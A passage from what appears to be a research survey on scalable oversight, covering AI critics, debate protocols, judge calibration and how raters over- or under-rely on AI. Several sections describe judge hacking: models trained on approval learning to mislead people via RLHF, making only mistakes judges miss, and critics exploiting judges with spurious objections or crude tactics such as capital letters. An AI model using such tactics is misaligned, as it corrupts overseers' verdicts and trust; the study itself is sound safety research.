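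In the first three pairs, the judges accepted far fewer wrong solutions. Wrongful rejection did not increase in any pair, probably because these critics were free to agree and seldom objected without cause. Four of the five critics objected to only 1% to 5% of the right solutions, and the fifth to 16%. The critics more often made the mistake of endorsing wrong solutions, which they did 22% to 53% of the time.

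Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and if the judge checks the critic's claims. In one successful case, the critic argued that a program's lower limit was too low, and the judge confirmed this with its own test case. In one unsuccessful case, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, but the judge made up a line of code that handled zero and accepted the program.

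In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges also checked less themselves once a critic was involved. Because both problems occurred together, the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A later version of the post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and says that the judge must be above a certain level of ability.

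For model judges, a single critique worked as well as a critique followed by rebuttals. If the same is true of people, leaving out the rebuttals would save human judges a lot of reading. But a confident false objection may sway people more easily than it sways these models, so people may need to see the rebuttal.

### Whether a criticism is worth reading

OpenAI's later code reviewer makes fewer comments so that more of them are right. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that engineers will bypass a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high expected value. If a comment has a probability *p* of being right, saves *S* when it is right, costs *V* to check and does further harm *F* when it is wrong, that value is

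$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Suppose a real bug report saves an hour, checking any report takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another half hour. A report is then worth making if it has more than a 44% chance of being right. The second critic in Ines's example barely meets this threshold when half of the arguments are sound, since 46% of its criticisms are real. When 95% of the arguments are sound, it falls far short, since only 6% of its criticisms are real.

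Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that they found many of the comments useful, but it does not measure how many were correct, because a credulous programmer may change code that already worked and a busy one may ignore a real bug.

Evidence from scientific peer review also suggests that AI critics can be useful overall even when many of their individual criticisms are unreliable. In a study described in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers. GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human review by 60.0% to 48.2% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, but its individual criticisms were less often correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people in a trial at the AI conference AAAI valued AI reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers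 had missed, but complained of nitpicking and misreadings.

A shared critique may also make judges' errors more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny trial in which four people rated a paper from the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with only one paper is weak evidence, but a majority vote will not correct an invented fault that every judge believes.

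### Raters who trust the help too much or too little

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues reported in 2024 on how people used an AI fact-checking assistant, and Jain and colleagues published the full results in 2025. Raters judged whether a chatbot's sentences were accurate. The researchers defined over-reliance as raters becoming less accurate with help when the assistant was wrong, and under-reliance as raters still giving the wrong verdict when it was right.

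The study focused on 280 sentences for which the AI had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. When the AI was right, raters scored 71.3% without help, 79.3% when they saw its search results and quoted evidence, and 86% when they also saw its reasoning and verdict. When the AI was wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdict made raters significantly less accurate than having no help. With the evidence alone they scored 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% they scored without help. Showing the verdict thus reduced under-reliance on the AI but increased over-reliance.

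By a later round, the raters had improved with practice, and the evidence no longer made them more accurate. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

Later studies of people found both credulity and resistance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that on questions where an AI had low confidence, people who saw its answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), many peer reviewers ignored an AI's comments on their draft reviews because they found them generic, and some resented being second-guessed. These reviewers were defending their own work, so people judging someone else's answer may be less resistant.

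### Is a criticism easier to check than the answer?

The case for critique assumes, as Saunders and colleagues state openly, that it is easier to verify a bug than to find one. If so, credulity should do less harm in critique, because the judge has only one place to check. This works well for the claim that 1,001 is prime. A judge can confirm the criticism "nobody tried 7" with one multiplication, and refute "the digits add up to 3" by adding them.

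Criticism helps less when the judge can't check the disputed point without also checking everything around it. A critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment traced a correct program without running it, skipped a step that lowered a counter, and reported the wrong output. When the other model pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its mistake. A judge who could run the program would see at once that the critic was wrong, but otherwise she would have to trace the program herself, which is about as hard as checking it without a critic. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can also be spread over many lines, a case they did not study.

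Specific criticisms are easier to check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) requires AI critics of mathematical solutions to quote the exact passage, explain why it fails and show how the failure defeats a required conclusion. Quoting exposes misreadings, and the last requirement removes trivial complaints. Length limits may also help. In early trials for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), critics without length limits soon learned to persuade an AI judge with long-winded output.

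The judge must also know enough to check the criticism. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decided whether to adopt flawed AI suggestions for their research proposals. Those who rejected a suggestion that rested on an invalid inference usually identified the flaw, but students paid less attention to whether a suggestion's factual claims were true. A fault invented by the AI may therefore be harder to catch when it depends on an outside fact, such as a theorem's exact conditions, than when it contradicts the text.

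*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judges assess critiques of critiques, and reports that this was effective in experiments with people. It suggests that each extra level shifts attention from details to general principles. This could make judging easier, but an invented fault is often wrong only in its details, so judges may miss the error.

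Even a judge who is good at spotting invented faults will wrongly reject some sound arguments because of them. Suppose Ines still believes 80% of the second critic's real faults but only 20% of its invented ones. Her *h* is then 81% and her *f* 24%. If half of the arguments are sound, she is right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70% alone. If 95% are sound, she is right only 81% of the time, compared with 88% alone. In that case, the critic is worth having only if accepting an unsound argument is at least seven times as harmful as rejecting a sound one.

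Checking criticisms also does not catch the faults a critic misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. If Ines accepted every argument that the accurate critic did not criticise, her *f* would be 46%, almost as high as with no critic.

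## When models are trained on biased approval

In training, unlike in the examples so far, Ines's verdicts affect the arguments she reads next. If developers reward a model each time she accepts one of its arguments, it will produce more of the kinds of arguments she accepts, whether or not they are sound.

### Two ways to earn the same approval

Suppose half of a model's arguments are sound, and Ines accepts 90% of the sound ones. The unsound half contains two equally common kinds of mistake. She accepts 10% of the arguments with the first kind, which she usually notices, and 90% of those with the second, which she usually misses. Her false acceptance rate is then 50%, as before.

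| | Share sound (π) | *h* | *f* | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| The model stops making mistakes | 100% | 90% | – | 90% |
| The model makes only the mistakes she misses | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both changes raise the model's approval by the same amount, so a developer who sees only Ines's verdicts cannot tell them apart. In the last row her false acceptance rate has nearly doubled, although she judges as she did before. Researchers call this *judge hacking*, in which a model learns to win approval through a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. It doesn't require intent to deceive. It is most likely on problems the model cannot solve, where making different mistakes is easier than avoiding them.

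Replacing an unsound argument with a sound one raises the model's chance of approval by *h* − *f*. For Ines this is 40 percentage points before training and zero in the last row, so a rise in *f* also removes the reward for sound arguments. A leaning towards acceptance reduces that reward even before training. With Ines's *d'* of 1.28, *h* − *f* would be 48 points if she had no leaning and 23 points if her leaning were twice as strong.

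Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections, because false acceptances teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. This seems right for occasional errors. But a judge who rejects nearly everything also has an *h* − *f* close to zero, so a model can learn little from her.

### People's verdicts before and after training

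Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave the first demonstration with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models by ordinary methods, without any instruction or reward designed to make them misleading, and compared how well people judged the models' outputs before and after training.

In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could read the passage and saw the model's answer and argument. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

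Developers usually train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward, instead of having people rate every output during training. Wen and colleagues did this twice for the reading task, once with people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train such a model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

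| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

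The models' correctness hardly improved, so we can treat it as unchanged and work out where the extra approval came from. Accepting more outputs always raises approval, but it lowers people's error rate if those outputs are right and raises it if they are wrong. On this assumption, the figures imply that people accepted 8 to 14 more wrong outputs per hundred. They accepted one more right output per hundred with the Chatbot Arena reward, no more in programming, and about five fewer with the other reading reward. People had become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and a stricter standard would not fix that.

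Carelessness does not explain the change, because the freelancers used their full three minutes with both versions and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's wrong answers were generally more coherent and seemed better supported, and its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the checks people tended to run. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correctness, it became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem lay in the reward rather than in training itself.

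The programming result is less surprising than the others, since the researchers built people's known weakness into the reward. The Chatbot Arena result is the most informative, because that reward came from ordinary users' preferences. The study does not show whether credulity, yes-saying or fluency was responsible, and its models are now far out of date. Judges with hours instead of minutes might also have been harder to mislead.

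### Training against AI judges

Later training experiments have mostly used AI judges, which are much cheaper than human judges. These experiments show what happens when a model trains against a judge that never changes, but the size of the effect may be quite different with human judges.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on school mathematics problems using various AI judges that did not see the correct answers. The table covers the larger model.

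| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Rewarding the same model for correct answers raised its accuracy by about five points, so the model had room to improve. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong ones by the end, but even the best judge's false acceptance rate rose from 22% to 54%. In one wrong answer it accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

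Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern without any training, when a model wrote several answers and the judge's favorite was kept. Zhou also notes that the gap between approval and accuracy can be at most one minus the accuracy, so a model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points of undeserved approval, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60.

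*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents this. If that is right, better judges will delay or reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving asked whether the rules of debate could make up for a judge's systematic errors. He starts with a procedure that breaks a hard question into many smaller ones and has people answer only the smallest ones. Answering all of them would take far too long, so two debaters argue about which parts to check. Irving treats the people as an *oracle*, a computer science term for something that answers questions on request.

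If people make random errors, the procedure can use the most common answer from several of them. This doesn't remove systematic errors, so the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. If *H*(*x*) is the human answer to question *x*, and the distribution μ describes how often each question comes up, the assumption is

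$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\,[\,H(x)\ \text{is wrong}\,] \le \varepsilon$$

One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Irving lets Bob mark at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If people are wrong on no more than ε of the questions, Bob can correct exactly those answers, so Alice loses if she defends a false claim and Bob plays perfectly. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice can win with a true claim only if her argument would survive any such changes.

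Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single question, he will overwrite its answer. But if she has eleven arguments that share no questions and are each sufficient on their own, he can spoil only ten of them.

This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving thinks something similar may hold for realistic debaters but is not confident. In practice, a list of every marked question would be impossibly long, so he suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether it would mark each question as it comes up. Organisers could test the copy on random questions to check that it does not mark too many. However, the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance.

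The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε by experiment, because many important questions have no known right answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with plenty of time, and estimate ε from those answers. This requires knowing μ, which he concedes is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly, an option Irving admits "isn't amazing".

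Dai's objection still applies to the hardest questions. Expert teams may share the errors of the people they check, and the second method finds the largest ε that is practical for developers, which may not match people's error rate. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and the system stops working above 1%, the guarantee does not apply.

The comments on the UK AISI post also raise the opposite worry, that Bob may have too much power. If the questions relevant to a claim are a tiny fraction of all the questions people might face, Bob could overwrite all the relevant ones, and Alice would lose even with a true claim.

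Irving's model suits rare errors better than a general bias. If half of the arguments are sound, Ines misjudges 30% of them, and few cases could still be decided correctly if an opponent may overwrite 30% of the answers. Irving hopes to use other methods for errors in known places. That may work for acquiescence, since developers at least know that it produces too many yeses.

### Debaters who find the judge's errors

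Irving's assumption also depends on which questions μ covers. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but training rewards debaters for steering the debate toward questions that help them win, and those could come almost entirely from the 1% that people get wrong.

Developers could instead define ε for the questions that trained debaters actually raise, since they can observe those. They would then have to assume that people rarely err on these questions, even though the debaters may have chosen them because people get them wrong.

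Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, calls these places the judge's "cognitive blind spots" and argues that debaters can steer towards them. He develops the argument with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). In recursive debate, the debaters repeatedly split a disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can settle. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, but juries whose members make different errors may reduce the risk.

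Suppose a debater can split a false claim in 50 different ways, and the judge would get the decisive question wrong in 5% of them. A debater who picks at random succeeds 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 splits would work, and a debater trained for long enough may learn to find it. An honest opponent could lower that chance by objecting to a misleading split, but only if the judge understands the objection.

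A judge's average accuracy can therefore give false reassurance. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their experiment, where debaters argued for fixed statements and could not choose the ones most likely to mislead. The same limitation applies to the study by Liu and colleagues, in which manipulated speeches swayed judges without any training.

### When persuasion has an opponent

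Competition can also help the judge. Suppose training makes every argument one standard deviation more convincing, whether or not it is sound. If Ines hears one adviser, she accepts 99% of the sound arguments and 84% of the unsound ones, and her accuracy falls from 70% to 57%. In a debate, both sides become more convincing by the same amount, so she is still right 82% of the time.

Khan and colleagues made debaters and consultants more persuasive by having another model pick from more drafts of each argument, without telling that model which answer was right. AI judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, because the added persuasion helped the wrong answer more than the right one. In debate, the effects didn't just cancel out. The added persuasion helped the right answer more, so the judges became more accurate.

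The researchers selected among the models' drafts instead of training the models, so the debaters could not develop new strategies against the judge. The verified quotations also made wrong answers harder to defend. The human judges saw only highly persuasive debaters and consultants, so the study does not show whether more persuasion would make people more accurate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate during training itself, again with an AI judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces human raters with an AI judge. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions. In the debate version, a copy of the first model criticised each solution and received more reward the less the judge approved of the solution.

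Without the critic, the judge's approval rose throughout training, while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability gained with the critic matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early trials without length limits, it came to win almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. The judge rejected nearly everything, so the verdicts no longer rewarded being right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Instructions did not help much. Critics told to confirm correct solutions still learned to attack them, because only attacks earned reward. The researchers also trained a critic to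 persuade the judge of whichever verdict was true, but it improved only slowly.

According to the Google DeepMind paper, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues was less encouraging. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The two experiments are hard to compare because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training, and limited how long it could reason.

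Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions by the same model also failed. The model learned to hack this judge even faster than a judge shown a single solution. Comparing two answers may stop people from saying yes to everything, but it gives the model no reason to point out mistakes in the competing answer.

These AI judges fell for some crude tactics in the solutions, such as capital letters and claims that the judge had already been convinced. Most people would probably notice those, but people have other weaknesses. Nobody seems to have tested whether training with a critic makes a model's mistakes easier or harder for people to catch.

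### How persuasive models already are

The models in Wen's experiment were weak persuaders by current standards. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after chatting with a persuader.

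AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words, compared with 294 for AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had received extra coaching. This fits the finding that word limits restrained AI critics, although a model that only matches elite debaters is still very persuasive.

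The experiments measured opinions and donations, so they do not show how often people would accept an unsound argument. They also do not show harm if the models moved people towards well-supported conclusions. Jones and colleagues compared true and false claims directly and found that when people were unsure, models persuaded them of both equally well. False claims were relatively less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth, but people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

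Jones and colleagues suggest that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as models become more persuasive. The advantage grew for Khan's debaters, but they had opponents, unlike Jones's models. A model trained on the approval of a judge who hears only its side also has no opponent, and people will usually be unsure about the questions where they most need its help.

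## Question formats, warnings and instructions

A developer who cannot give the judge an opposing AI can still change the question she answers, or the warnings and instructions she gets before reading. These changes are easy to make, but some only make her stricter, so she rejects more sound arguments as well as more unsound ones.

| Measure | What it targets | Likely effect | Evidence with AI output |
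|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | Acquiescence | Removes yes-saying from the criterion | Common in experiments, but rarely tested on its own |
| Reversed questions | Acquiescence | Balances the criterion across judges | None |
| Naming the faulty step | Careless verdicts | May raise sensitivity, but can discourage rejection | Indirect |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Deference | Mostly a stricter criterion | Several experiments |
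| Seeing the AI's evidence without its verdict | Deference | Higher sensitivity | One study |
| General warning | Truth bias, repetition | Stricter criterion | Almost none |
| Judging truth while reading | Repetition | Removes the extra belief for a while | None |
| Considering the opposite | Confirmation and belief bias | Higher sensitivity | Indirect and mixed |
| Checklist | Skipped checks | Higher sensitivity if the items fit the task | None |

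### Changing the question

A judge who has to choose between two answers cannot simply say yes, but she can still be credulous if she hears only one side. Judges in Michael's human consultancies and in Rahman's experiment chose between two answers and still leaned towards the one the consultant defended. Acquiescence cannot explain those leanings, and the two-answer format did not prevent them. The format also forces the judge to endorse a mistake if both answers are wrong.

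Reversing the question for half of the raters spreads the effect of acquiescence evenly but does not remove it. In the earlier example, where a fifth of raters always said yes, the two groups together would let through 46% of the unsound arguments, halfway between the rates for the two wordings, and accuracy would stay at 64%. A developer could instead ask every rater both questions, about different arguments, and exclude those who always say yes. The remaining raters would be right 67.5% of the time, but a fifth of the ratings would be discarded.

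Asking judges to locate the error helps to separate real detection from lucky rejection. Suppose a judge reads 100 unsound arguments, each with ten steps, one of them faulty. She rejects 50, naming the faulty step in 30 cases and a sound step in 20. If she named sound steps only when guessing at random, she must have guessed about 22 times, since nine in ten guesses would be wrong. About two of her 30 correct answers were therefore lucky, and she found the fault in only about 28 of the 50 arguments she rejected. This estimate understates her detection if she sometimes knew the conclusion was false but could not say where the argument failed.

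If judges must correct any argument they reject, rejecting an argument takes more work than accepting it. People accepted more wrong figures when Beck and colleagues made them supply the right figure after answering "incorrect". A developer could even out the work by asking judges who accept an argument to name the step they trust least and say how they checked it.

### Answering before the AI does

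In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested *cognitive forcing*, designs that make people think before they can accept an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they simply saw the suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed too many. They also disliked the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

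People who follow fewer wrong suggestions may be judging better or may just trust the AI less. Less trust can do harm, as in the *Beyond AI advice* datasets, where people who had already answered switched to the AI's answer too rarely. But answering first does not always make people cautious. Recchia's participants also answered first, and they still leaned towards accepting GPT-3.5's answers.

A judge's first answer is useful even if she should not stick to it. Suppose she is right on 60% of two-choice questions, the AI is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 45 questions in every 100, and the AI is right on 30 of those, so she should side with the AI if she has no other information. But those 45 questions also include 15 of the AI's 25 mistakes, so they are the best ones to check further.

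Another way to make the judge think is to withhold the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers had a *d'* of 0.85 without help and 1.18 when they saw only the AI's evidence, if we count agreement with the AI as acceptance. Their criterion barely moved. This is one of the few interventions here that seems to have improved how well people tell right AI answers from wrong ones, although the benefit did not last once the fact-checkers had more practice.

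### Warnings and the repetition effect

Most research on warnings concerns the tendency to believe repeated claims. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, tested whether the timing of a warning matters. Across three experiments, 906 participants read 36 trivia claims, half of them false, and later judged these together with 36 new ones. Before reading, some participants learned that some or half of the claims were false. Others learned this after reading but before judging, or not at all.

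| Repeated claims judged true | No warning | Warning only before judging | Warning before reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, after 3 to 6 days | 70% | – | 60% |
| Experiment 2, after 20 minutes | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Experiment 3, after 20 minutes | – | 76% | 61% |

People judged about half of the claims they had not seen before to be true, whatever warning they received. Across the experiments, repetition had an effect of 0.68 standard deviations with a warning before reading, 1.42 with no warning and 1.55 with a warning only before judging, so a late warning did not reduce the effect. Jalbert and colleagues think early warnings work because they lead people to consider alternatives while reading. For example, a warned reader who sees the claim that a triathlon begins with cycling might wonder whether it begins with swimming.

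People could barely tell true claims from false ones in any condition, and the early warning did not make them better at it. We can therefore treat the percentages in the table as rough values of both *h* and *f*. On that basis, the warning raised the criterion for repeated claims by 0.27 in the first experiment and by about 0.4 in the other two.

*Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) also found that a warning lowered belief in repeated claims but not in new ones. Two further experiments mixed unfamiliar claims with obviously true or obviously false statements. People believed both the repeated and the new claims less when the surrounding statements were obviously false. A judge who spots a few absurd mistakes in an AI's work may likewise become warier of the rest, including the parts that are right.

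The wider literature gives less support for warnings. Ye and colleagues found a repetition effect of 0.34 with a warning at first reading and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not significant. Only 41 of their 366 effect sizes came from studies that clearly gave no such warning, so the comparison is weak. They also suggest that asking people to judge truth already warns them that some claims may be false, so an explicit warning adds little.

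Explaining the bias to people does not reliably help either. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) told participants about the repetition effect and asked them to prevent it. This made no significant difference until the researchers added reminders and comprehension questions, and even then it only reduced the effect. People also keep relying on information after learning that it was wrong, which is called *continued influence*. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning about this was only partly effective. An AI that corrects itself halfway through an argument may therefore leave some readers relying on the original mistake.

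Asking people to judge each claim as they read it counters the effect of repetition better than labelling claims as advertising. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) showed people statements about invented products, labelled as advertising, as scientific findings or not at all. Repetition increased belief among the 527 people who only read the statements. Neither the advertising label nor the share of statements that were advertising (20% or 60%) made a significant difference. Among the 519 people who rated the truth of each statement at first reading, repetition had no significant effect.

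Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their earlier verdict and so rely less on how familiar the statement feels. They also cite evidence that the repetition effect returns after a week. Jalbert and colleagues mention research in which early truth judgments helped only with false claims that people had the knowledge to reject. Bell's participants could hardly have known anything about the invented brands, so knowledge may not always be necessary.

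A developer could ask judges for a verdict on each step of an AI's argument before they read the next. Nobody seems to have tested this with arguments. One risk is that people who approve a faulty step may feel committed to it. A general warning would probably add little for paid raters, who already know their job is to judge. It could help someone more if they read an AI's explanation out of interest and rely on it days later.

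### What suspicion does in lie detection

Experiments on lying give the clearest evidence that suspicion is different from skill at detecting lies. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies in which suspicion consistently made people believe less but had mixed effects on accuracy, perhaps because the truths they disbelieved offset the extra lies they caught.

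Stel's group argued that distrust can make people worse at detecting lies. They had participants watch videos of liars and truth-tellers while either narrowing their eyes, which was meant to induce distrust, or widening them. Participants who widened their eyes rated liars as more deceitful than truth-tellers, while those who narrowed them did the reverse. The researchers attributed this partly to false beliefs about liars, such as that they avoid eye contact.

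Levine doubts both the finding and the explanation. The reversal was as large as two standard deviations in one study, whereas people in other research do slightly better than chance. Signs such as eye contact are nearly useless, so relying on them should bring accuracy closer to chance, not push it far below. He adds that results can vary widely when a study uses only a few speakers, because some honest people look shifty and some liars do not. This objection is strong because the first study used eight video clips.

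Suspicion cannot help judges much when there are few signs of deception to find. Hartwig and Bond conclude in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently improves detection more than teaching people which signs to look for. Levine expects careful thought to help when the content of a message is informative and the listener knows the context. This is encouraging only for judges who know the subject of the argument. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the judges who noticed manipulation were no more accurate than the others.

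Some people are already too sceptical. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants, and found that people were better at recognising false news than true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. A general warning would make such readers even more sceptical.

### When a general warning is worth having

Suppose a warning lowers Ines's false acceptance rate from 50% to 40% and her hit rate from 90% to 85%. Her *d'* hardly changes (1.28 to 1.29), but her criterion rises by 0.25, from −0.64 to −0.39. That is about the same size as the shift in Jalbert's first experiment.

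The warning prevents false acceptances in a tenth of the unsound arguments and causes false rejections in a twentieth of the sound ones. It is worth having if

$$0.10\,(1-\pi)\,C_{FA} > 0.05\,\pi\,C_{FR}$$

which is the same as

$$\frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FR}} > \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

| | 10% sound | 50% sound | 95% sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false acceptances per 1,000 arguments | 90 | 50 | 5 |
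| Extra false rejections per 1,000 arguments | 5 | 25 | 47.5 |
| Accuracy before the warning | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| Accuracy after the warning | 62.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| How bad a false acceptance must be, relative to a false rejection | 1/18 as bad | half as bad | 9.5 times as bad |

If accepting an unsound argument is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the warning does more good than harm as long as fewer than two-thirds of the arguments are sound. When 95% are sound, the warning raises the share of accepted arguments that are sound only from 97.2% to 97.6%.

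Warning only about suspicious arguments works much better. Suppose 950 of 1,000 arguments are sound, and a developer can flag 60 of the 1,000 as suspicious, of which 30 are unsound. If Ines gets the warning only for those 60, and it has the same effect on her as before, it prevents 3 false acceptances and causes 1.5 false rejections. Warning her about all 1,000 would prevent only 2 more false acceptances and cause 46 more false rejections.

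### Considering the opposite

Telling people how to judge fairly works better than just telling them to be fair. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. People normally rate the study that agrees with them as better research. An instruction to be objective and unbiased did not correct this, but a second instruction corrected it by having people ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

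Considering the opposite could raise a judge's sensitivity, even though belief bias may look like a shifting criterion. Suppose Ines's prior opinions raise the apparent support of half of the arguments by half a standard deviation and lower that of the other half by the same amount, regardless of soundness. On any one topic, only her criterion changes. Across all topics, her opinions act as noise and reduce her *d'* from 1.28 to about 1.14. If the technique completely removed the influence of her opinions, her *d'* would return to 1.28.

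It can also lead to better checks. A judge who has read that 1,001 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 might ask what she would expect to see if the number were not prime after all. She would expect some other factor, so she has a reason to try 7. But she needs to know enough to think of the check. Recchia and colleagues effectively did this for half of their participants by showing them an argument for each answer, which reduced deference but did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

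### Checklists

In 2007 Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave Florida trial judges three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and the judges solved an average of only 1.23. The researchers argued that judges rely too much on intuition in court and suggested checklists, among other remedies, to make them consider each relevant factor. The study provides evidence of the problem, but it did not test whether checklists would improve verdicts.

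A checklist should raise the sensitivity of someone judging an AI's argument if it prompts checks that she can do and would otherwise skip. It will not help with a flaw that none of its items covers. The wording also matters. A tired rater can answer a yes-or-no question such as "Have you checked the calculation?" without doing anything, but "What result did you get when you repeated the calculation?" is harder to answer without doing the work.

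If developers train a model on verdicts from judges who always use the same ten-item checklist, the model could also learn to make only mistakes that the checklist misses. In a similar case, Wen and colleagues' model learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run. Developers could reduce this risk by varying some of the items and by having experts examine a sample of the accepted arguments without the list.

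## Calibrating judges and paying them for accuracy

A developer who gives judges a warning or a checklist also needs to check whether it worked. The judges' acceptance rate cannot show this, because it depends on how many of the arguments are sound. The usual solution is to mix in *known-answer items*, arguments the developer already knows are sound or unsound.

### Working out the share of sound arguments

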